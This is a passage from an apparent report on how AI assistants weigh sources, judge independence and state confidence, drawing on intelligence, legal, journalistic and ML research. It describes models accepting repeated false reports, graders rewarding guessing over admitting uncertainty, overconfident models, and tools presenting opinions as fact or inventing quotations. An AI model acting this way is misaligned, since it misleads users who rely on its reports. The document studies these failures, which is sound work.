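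They also tested whether repeating a report makes language models more likely to accept its claim. They made up false claims about invented people, showed four models one or more reports of each claim from invented outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. With three identical reports instead of one, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6 to 71 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 21 to 90 percent for phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93 percent after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to exact copies, but it accepted every false claim when three reports differed in wording.

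Telling the models in a note that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when given the note, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64 percent of the false claims based on a single report without the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the reprints as one source. All four models are well behind the current best, and newer ones may handle such notes better.

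### Asking more models

A user might instead ask the same model several times, or ask several models and trust the answer they agree on. Models from different companies may share mistakes, as the two teams with the faulty gauge did, because they were trained on much of the same text, even though they don't copy one another's answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

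Newer results are similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

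effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number for the three models is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Ten weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of about 3.5. Errors in the answer key may account for part of the correlation among the strong models, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong key.

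Asking one model repeatedly adds even less independent evidence than asking different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65.

Using different models can still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families, and panels with less correlated errors gained more from voting. But the gain almost vanished on two difficult benchmarks when the panel consisted of equally strong frontier models. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model on the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15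 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

If five models read the inspectors' report and all find "two girders" in it, their agreement is some evidence that the report contains that figure, but it adds no evidence about the bridge itself.

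### What software can check

An automatic check for independence could compare the text, publication times and cited origins of two pages. Shared text is the easiest of these to measure. Metales and colleagues compared the five-word sequences in each pair of articles, and their program found 92 percent of the reprints that they had lightly edited, the way newspapers edit agency stories. It found none of the 600 versions that three language models had paraphrased.

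Rewriting usually preserves names and figures, so the researchers also measured what share of the names, numbers and quotations in a later article was missing from the earlier one. They classified the later article as a copy if that share was below 40 percent. This test caught 81 to 91 percent of the machine rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognized only 11 of 63 pairs in which human journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists tend to add details. It also misses more rewrites when the rewriter invents a few details.

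Publication times can rule out some copying, since an article can't copy a later one, but they don't establish independence, because two outlets may receive the same press release at the same moment. A named origin, such as an agency credit or "according to the inspectors", is better evidence, but editors often cut such credits. Different names can also hide a common origin. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that compares who made a claim, which model family processed it and where it came from upstream. One of its tests treated Simple English articles and their standard English counterparts as the work of separate editorial communities, although writers often produce the Simple English version by simplifying the standard one.

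A judge model can assess all these clues together. Zhao and colleagues trained a small judge model on a checklist that included tracing citations to their origins. Its overall grade was correct in 83.9 percent of 1,160 partly constructed test cases.

Even a low error rate matters when someone is trying to deceive the system. If a program recognizes each copy with probability 0.92, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent, and one missed copy, counted as a second source, satisfies a two-source rule. An attacker can therefore improve the odds by publishing more copies. These checks don't catch sources that agree on a lie beforehand and write it up separately.

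### When one document is enough

A strict two-source rule also rejects true claims that have only one source. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, half of the true claims came from a single origin, and a rule requiring two origins blocked that half. The scale that Zhao and colleagues use has the same drawback, because an honest answer can earn at most 3 of 7 points if every page that supports a claim goes back to one origin.

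In the bridge calculation, the inspectors' report had a likelihood ratio of only 4. If they would instead report two cracked girders with probability 0.95 when the girders are cracked and 0.01 when they are not, the ratio would be 95, and their report alone would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.96. Three independent sources with ratios of 4 would raise it only to 0.94. For some claims, a single document is almost conclusive. For example, a signed closure order is very strong evidence that the town has closed the bridge, because the town closes a bridge by signing such an order.

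Newsrooms make the same exception. AP (2024) has reporters hold an anonymously sourced story while they look for more sources, but in rare cases it accepts one authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question. Curveball is a reason to apply this exception cautiously, since the technical detail in his reports helped convince analysts. Detail is a poor substitute for knowing that a source was in a position to observe the facts, and this was never clear for Curveball as it is for the inspectors.

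An assistant can therefore state the number of girders based on the inspection report alone, as long as it names the report as its only source. Citing all four links would break Reuters' rule against the false plural, even though every link supports the claim.

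## Stating how sure one is

An assistant may be able to state the number of cracked girders without a qualifier, based on the inspection report. No document can establish when the bridge will reopen, so the assistant writes that it will "probably" reopen in autumn. The usefulness of that answer depends on how the resident interprets "probably".

### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who served on the board that had approved the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members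 what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, though they had all agreed to the wording.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary with a chart. They first listed 11 expressions and attached odds to each, but found that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could justify. They then started from the numbers and kept five grades, from "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent) to "almost certain" (about 93 percent), each with a margin. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility". Kent called the colleagues who resisted "poets". Their best argument was that many readers would miss a word's exact meaning, however carefully an analyst chose it. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on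 "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

ODNI's Directive 203 now requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
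| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Under the directive, "the bridge will probably reopen in autumn" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. On Kent's chart, "probable" meant 63 to 87 percent. Either range works as long as the reader knows which one applies.

An analyst writing in The Cipher Brief complains that colleagues rarely use the scale and that it requires them to judge human behavior in steps of five percentage points. The complaint about five-point steps is exaggerated, because most of the bands are 10 to 25 points wide. The complaint about rare use is more serious, because a reader who looks up "likely" in the table will be misled if the writer never consulted it.

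Analysts could avoid the problem by stating probabilities as numbers. The Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its major product lines in January 1976, according to a history published by the CIA. Almost forty years later, ODNI was still looking for better ways to convey uncertainty as it revised Directive 203.

### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analyst understands the topic.

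Suppose a town has records of 100 similar bridge repairs, 70 of which finished on schedule. An analyst there could put the chance of an autumn reopening at 70 percent. An analyst in another town, with records of only ten repairs, seven of which finished on schedule, could arrive at the same figure. If each town then learns of one more late repair, the first estimate falls to 69 percent and the second to 64 percent. Both analysts can write "likely", but the first has reason to be much more confident. An analyst can also be highly confident that an event is unlikely. If the new steel can't arrive before June, the bridge is very unlikely to reopen in May, and an analyst who has seen the delivery contract can be confident of that.

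The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could take "We have high confidence that the bridge will probably reopen in autumn" to mean that it will almost certainly reopen then. Analysts would instead write that the bridge will probably reopen in autumn, then explain in a separate sentence how good the evidence is.

The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons shows why it matters to explain the basis for stated confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University points out that the estimate used confidence language without explaining it. To explain why they were confident about biological weapons, the agencies would have had to address how much of that confidence came from Curveball.

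### Courts, laboratories and newsrooms

Courts use standards of proof to set how sure a jury must be. In most American civil cases, the party making a claim must show that it is more likely true than not. Some issues require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The verdict shows whether the jury thought the standard was met, but not how sure the jury was. If the jury in the injured driver's case thinks it 51 percent likely that the town was negligent, it should find negligence, just as it would at 99 percent.

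A standard of proof reflects the relative cost of mistakes. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury that puts the probability of guilt at p should convict only when

10 × (1 − p) < p

which means that p must exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent. Courts generally decline to attach such a number to reasonable doubt.

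Scientists report numbers with intervals. An engineer might write that a crack is 12 millimeters long, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 14. If many teams repeated the measurements and calculated intervals the same way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true length. An interval covers only the sources of error in the statistical model. If every team used the same faulty gauge, the intervals could be narrow and all miss the true length. Medical reviewers therefore add a rating such as GRADE's "low certainty", which can apply even to a precise estimate. This rating is close to what intelligence analysts call confidence.

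Reporters have no shared scale for words like "likely", "expected to" and "could", and "could" fits any event that isn't impossible. They usually attribute a forecast to someone else, as in "officials expect the bridge to reopen in autumn". Readers then know whose judgment it is, but not how often such officials are right.

### Calibration

Someone who attaches probabilities to many claims can find out how well the numbers match reality. A speaker is calibrated if, for every stated probability q,

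P(claim is true | stated probability is q) = q

Speakers who say they are 70 percent sure should be right 70 percent of the time. A single claim can't show whether they meet this standard. A forecast that a bridge had a 70 percent chance of reopening in autumn may have been sound even if the bridge reopened in winter.

People can give probabilities that closely match how often events happen. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* grouped a crowd's forecasts in steps of five percentage points and compared them with the actual frequencies. The average squared gap was 0.0015, which corresponds to a typical gap of about four percentage points.

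*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) provides the best evidence from intelligence work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes assessed 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that they were very well calibrated and also separated events that happened from events that did not. The analysts' main fault was expressing more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy. Yet they rarely gave probabilities between 40 and 60 percent.

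This shows that analysts can meet the norm and that outsiders can measure whether they do, but not that a table of terms or a directive produced the good results. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that agencies adopted many of their analytic practices without systematic testing, because prominent insiders endorsed them, and that some could make analysis worse.

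Scientific training doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared lead researchers' predictions for their trials with the results. On average, they gave their trials a 59.6 percent chance of achieving the primary outcome, but 43.3 percent did. They gave a 72.2 percent chance of finishing on time, but 13.4 percent did.

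Researchers usually summarize a language model's calibration as the expected calibration error. They sort its answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose an assistant gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60 percent, of which 24 are right. The first group is off by ten percentage points and the second is exact, so the weighted average error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. Comparing only the overall averages can hide mistakes in opposite directions. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people predicted 60.6 percent of games correctly and thought they had got 58.7 percent right. These averages are close, but they combine people who were too sure with people who were not sure enough.

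### Why the honest probability scores best

A developer who wants calibrated answers needs a score that a model can't improve by exaggerating. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome a, where a is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (q − a)²

Lower scores are better. If the speaker's true probability is p, the expected score is

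p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the speaker's own probability. If p is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.9 and 0.30 for stating certainty.

Statisticians call a score "proper" if speakers do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the stated probability q and the outcome a (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), is proper. Some other reasonable-looking scores aren't, including the plain distance between q and a. If the speaker's actual probability p is 0.7, the expected penalty under that score is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the speaker claims certainty (q = 1).

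*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts that the American intelligence community used Brier scores to pick the winners of the forecasting tournaments it commissioned between 2011 and 2015. A Brier score measures the error in probability forecasts, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Researchers leading clinical trials also scored 0.25 when forecasting their trials' primary outcomes, and did worse on recruitment (0.38) and completion dates (0.52).

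### Why models guess

Most tests of language models don't ask for a probability. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and declining earns none, so a model maximizes its score by guessing even when p is tiny. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

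They also explain why models lack the knowledge. In a simplified setting, they show that after initial training, a model's error rate on facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. The closure of a small town's bridge may well be such a fact. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers choose between models partly on benchmark scores, which favor models that answer.

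*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all the questions and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Their remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the chosen confidence threshold. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right, answering pays on average if

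p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 90 percent likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should decline. At exactly 75 percent, answering and declining have the same expected score. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to two-thirds, but the 2026 paper has the correct figure. A penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 10/11, as in the calculation from Blackstone's ratio.

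The right threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. Since no grader can know how much harm each error would do, they suggest stating the rule openly, so that a model can hold back unless guessing is harmless. When they stated the rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

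They also tested, on four models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also removed some right ones, so a developer who adopted it would lower the model's score under ordinary grading.

### Training for calibrated confidence

A threshold produces only an answer or a refusal. Developers can also train a model to state a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes its own uncertainty and writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

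a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

Combining the two goals might seem to make them compete, since a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. Using the earlier formula for the Brier score, it is

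p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Reporting confidence honestly (q = p) is still best. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the cases, they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model would meet questions it couldn't answer from the text. They compared it with the same model trained only for correctness:

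| | Trained for correctness | Trained with RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, including mathematics and trivia, the average error was still 21 percentage points. That is better than the 40 points of the model before either kind of training, but too large for a user to take the stated confidence at face value. The reward mattered more than the instruction to analyze uncertainty. When the model trained for correctness was given that instruction, its error on familiar questions fell only from 37 points to 34.

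Small changes to the reward can spoil the training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a model with three billion parameters on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. They also tried doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR. The expected reward for an honest report is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half, while a worthless answer with zero confidence earns 0. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 62.7 to 53.0 percent on the easy ones and from 21.0 to 9.6 percent on the hard ones. Models trained on faulty rewards sometimes wrote "Unknown" with confidence 0. A user might prefer that to a bad guess, but the threshold of one half was an unintended result of doubling the penalty.

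Tan and colleagues also show how RLCR relates to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. Imagine that a model states confidence c, and that a grader enters its answer in every quiz with a threshold t below c and records "I don't know" in the rest. If the grader gives each quiz a weight of 2(1 − t) and adds up the scores, the totals are

- for a correct answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²
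- for a wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −c²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so RLCR trains a model for all thresholds at once. The user can decide after training how much confidence to require.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retested RLCR by training models on mathematics. The newer Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.22 on other subjects after RLCR, compared with 0.48 after training for correctness alone. RLCR did more harm to an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose accuracy in mathematics was 52.1 percent instead of 59.5.

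The paper's own method, RL-ARC, also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. It penalizes a gap between confidence in the answer and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced Qwen3-8B's error on other subjects to 0.17 and recovered more than half of Llama's lost accuracy. With the extra penalties, the model scores slightly better if it states less than its true probability. That helps offset the usual overconfidence, but an honest number is no longer guaranteed to score best.

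### How well current models do

All these training experiments used small models. Tests of larger ones give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found calibration errors of about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.34 for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

Results also vary by task. On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and worse overconfidence in other models. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence level, that level differed from its actual accuracy by less than one percentage point. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly well calibrated even though only 41 percent of its answers were right, so a model can be weak at a task and still usefully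 indicate when its answers may be wrong.

More recent models are not necessarily better calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions they had to research. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 percent confidence on average and was right about 82 percent of the time. It stated between 90 and 100 percent confidence for nearly all its answers, so users could seldom use the number to spot an error. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

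Overconfidence of this kind would also defeat a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is told to answer only when it is more than 90 percent confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of 9 for an error. A model that is 98 percent confident but right only 82 percent of the time will answer and earn an average of 0.82 − 0.18 × 9, or −0.8 points, which is worse than declining every question.

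### What a calibrated number leaves out

A speaker can be perfectly calibrated and still tell people almost nothing. Suppose 60 percent of closed bridges reopen on schedule. An assistant that gives every bridge a 60 percent chance is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone whose bridge is an exception. A better assistant might give half the bridges a 90 percent chance and the other half 30 percent, with each group reopening on schedule at the predicted rate. Both assistants have zero calibration error, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.24. Auditors can therefore catch uninformative hedging by reporting the Brier score alongside the calibration error.

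They can also measure how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. Calibration error alone doesn't show this. RL-ARC reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error outside mathematics from 0.50 to 0.16, mostly by making the model less confident in all its answers. Right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones only 54 percent of the time.

A calibrated speaker may also have no evidence about the case at hand. An assistant that knows only how long bridge repairs usually take can give a sound 70 percent estimate for this bridge without having read anything about it. Similarly, a friend who knows only the odds can tell you that your lottery ticket lost. Such estimates can be honest, but they don't replace a source. Directive 203 therefore calls for the basis of a judgment as well as its likelihood, and an assistant can provide both by telling the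 resident that its estimate comes from other repairs.

A good explanation is weak evidence that a particular forecast is right, but stronger evidence that the forecaster is accurate over a season. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score more than 55,000 explanations from a forecasting tournament for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics from past cases. The combined score correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. It was better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best ones. Human raters did worse, partly because they favored long explanations, and length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

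Users may misread the number and the reasons even if both are sound, as Kent's readers did. A table of definitions helps only those who look at it. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers in 24 countries came closer to the intended meaning of probability terms in climate reports when the numerical range stood next to the word. An assistant can easily put a number next to the word too. It could tell the resident that the bridge will probably reopen in autumn (about a 70 percent chance) because seven of ten similar repairs finished on schedule.

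Putting a number on every claim would be tiresome, and some of the numbers would be absurd. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. "I don't know" is a clearer answer to such questions, and the assistant can keep percentages for forecasts and disputed facts that somebody has to act on.

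## Keeping reported fact apart from inference

When an assistant tells a resident that "the bridge will probably reopen in autumn," the resident can tell that the date is uncertain, but not whether the town announced it or the assistant inferred it. All four professions hold that the audience should be able to tell what a source said from what the speaker concluded. A reader can check a reported claim by opening the source, but a conclusion can be wrong even if every source is right, so the reader has to check the reasoning too.

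### How the professions draw the line

ODNI's Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments are conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the information, and explain how a false assumption would affect the judgment. The autumn forecast, for example, assumes that this repair will take about as long as similar ones.

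The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to name signs that would make one more or less likely. For example, the town may have shut the bridge because a truck had damaged the railing, and the closure order would then probably mention the railing. McMahon adds that an AI tool should explain why it found the alternative less persuasive. In the Iraq case, analysts assumed that the wall across the mobile laboratories' path was temporary. Under this standard, they would have had to state that assumption and weigh the possibility that Curveball was wrong.

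Courts once tried to draw the line more strictly. The textbook section *§ 23.04 Key Points* explains that at common law, ordinary witnesses could testify to facts but not to opinions, inferences or conclusions, with an exception for "shorthand" descriptions. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 701. Opinion Testimony by Lay Witnesses* now allows an opinion if it is rationally based on what the witness perceived, helps the jury, and doesn't depend on the specialized knowledge that Rule 702 reserves for experts. The notes to the rule cite a Tennessee case where the court said that an ordinary witness with experience could testify that a substance looked like blood, but that only an expert could say that bruising around the eyes indicates skull trauma. Similarly, a cyclist could say that a girder looked cracked, but only an engineer could say that the crack made the bridge unsafe.

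Rule 701's drafters thought it practically impossible to define a "fact" by rule, after a century of litigation over the word in another part of the law. They relied on opposing lawyers instead. A lawyer has a reason to bring out the details, because a detailed account convinces a jury more than a broad assertion. If a witness has no details to give, the other side can expose that. In 2011 the rule's editors deleted the word "inference", partly because no important court decision had depended on distinguishing it from "opinion".

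Newspapers and journals separate fact from inference mainly by where they put the text. Newspapers keep opinion columns apart from news and often label a reporter's interpretation "analysis". An engineer writing a paper reports crack lengths in the results section and attributes the cracks to heavy trucks in the discussion. Someone with the whole page or paper can see these signals, but an assistant that retrieves a single paragraph may not receive the heading that identifies it as opinion.

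### Three hard sentences

If a minister said that inspections were late, a writer who reports that the minister "admitted" they were late also implies that the claim is true and that the minister was reluctant to make it. Using "said" would report the statement without adding either implication.

Suppose a survey of all 50 American states gets 30 replies, and 18 of those states report a shortage of money for bridge repairs. A writer then reports that "most states say they lack money for bridge repairs." Eighteen is most of the states that replied, but not most states. The writer also inferred the claim by counting replies, and no source said it.

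In McMahon's example, a surveillance team sees an espionage suspect run red lights, drive the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. "The driver drove evasively" is an inference from these observations, since a lost driver might do the same. McMahon would let an AI tool suggest that the suspect was trying to avoid surveillance, as long as it first gave the observations and cited a source on what evasive driving looks like.

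Even the observations contain some interpretation. The notes to Rule 701 quote a court's list of things that nobody can describe without inference, including identity, distance and a person's manner. Requiring an AI system to report facts free of all inference would therefore be unreasonable. A more workable requirement is that it tell the reader when it adds a conclusion the source didn't draw.

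### What three tools did with 300 documents

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested whether AI tools meet this kind of requirement when journalists use them to search documents. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers on the fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They wrote five prompts, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow request for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers.

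The researchers ran each prompt with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except on ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100. They chose the smaller sets at random but always included two documents named in one of the prompts. One researcher then checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it used the documents | Retrieved passages | Read everything in the prompt | Retrieved passages and cited them |
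| Responses | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Responses with an error | 4 (40%) | 6 (40%) | 2 (13%) |
| Errors per faulty response | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the response counts that its methods section gives for ChatGPT and Gemini. The table uses the counts from the methods section, which fit the paper's other figures better. Those counts imply 36 errors in total, and the five errors that the paper rates "alarming" are 14 percent of 36, which matches the percentage it reports. In one of the five, ChatGPT described a TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, which the cited document never suggested.

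Most errors were of two kinds. Sometimes a tool made claims about a document that nothing in it supported, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". At other times a tool presented someone's opinion as undisputed fact, such as a senator's view, expressed at a hearing, that TikTok was dangerous. Phrases such as "is seen as" didn't fix this, because they leave out who sees it that way.

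Hagar and colleagues conclude that the models invent interpretations, not facts. This is slightly too strong, because they also found several made-up quotations and a wrongly expanded acronym. The difference between the tools is uncertain. If all three had the same error rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as unlikely as the one between NotebookLM and the other two about 15 percent of the time. The study used one topic, one grader and models from mid-2025, so it is better evidence of which kinds of error to look for than of how common they are now.

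### Why a check for invented names misses these errors

A program can check an answer for invented material by searching the sources for each name, number, date and quotation in it. Suppose a news story says that Councillor Ortiz told a hearing the bridge was a danger to drivers, and the assistant writes, "The bridge is a danger to drivers." This presents Ortiz's claim as fact, but the program misses the error because the sentence contains no name, number, date or quotation. Training on such a check could make the problem worse, because leaving out Ortiz's name removes a detail that could fail the check.

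A check for support can also miss the change because the story contains nearly the same words. A careful grader would notice that the story attributes the claim to Ortiz, but a hurried grader or weak judge model might not. It would help to ask the grader separately who makes the claim in the source and whether the answer names them.

### The bridge answer with labels

The assistant's original answer was that inspectors found cracks in two girders in March and that the bridge will probably reopen in autumn. With each sentence labeled by its basis, it might read:

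- **Reported:** The inspectors' March report records cracks in two girders.
- **Inferred:** The cracks are probably why the bridge is shut, though the report doesn't mention the closure.
- **Assumed:** This repair will take about as long as similar repairs did.
- **Inferred:** The bridge will probably reopen in autumn.

The resident can now see that nobody has announced a reopening date and that the assistant inferred the cause of the closure, which the first version only implied. But the answer has grown from 16 words to 47 and reads like a form. The labels account for only four of the extra words, and most of the others state what the short version left unsaid.

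Ordinary wording can convey most of the same information: "The inspectors' March report records cracks in two girders, which is probably why the bridge is shut. If the repair takes as long as similar ones did, the bridge will probably reopen in autumn." This takes 34 words and is easier to read. An AI company could also keep the labels in a hidden record and show them on request, but the model would still need time to generate them.

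### Grading the labels

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of labels that several later projects have adopted. A sentence is a quotation if it copies a source's wording, a compression if it paraphrases or summarizes, and an inference if it follows logically from the source. Quotations and compressions correspond roughly to reported fact. When people applied the labels, their agreement on which label fit was only 0.49 to 0.62 on a version of kappa for several graders. They agreed better on which source sentences were relevant (0.60 to 0.74).

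Models find inferences especially hard to label. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to add a source and a label to each sentence as it wrote. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 5:

| | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

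The judge marked models down for omitting a label that the reference answer used, so part of the gap may come from models that seldom label anything an inference. That is a serious fault, because the labels should show readers which statements are inferences. Overall accuracy can hide it. *VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same labels for 8,523 pieces of evidence in scientific documents, and 77 percent were quotations. A system that labelled everything a quotation would be right 77 percent of the time without ever identifying an inference.

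Rewarding the labels alone also has a drawback. When the GenProve researchers removed the part of the reward that compared the answer's text with a reference answer, the score for sources and labels rose from 51 to 60 out of 100, but a standard measure of the answer's overlap with the reference fell from 42 to 25.

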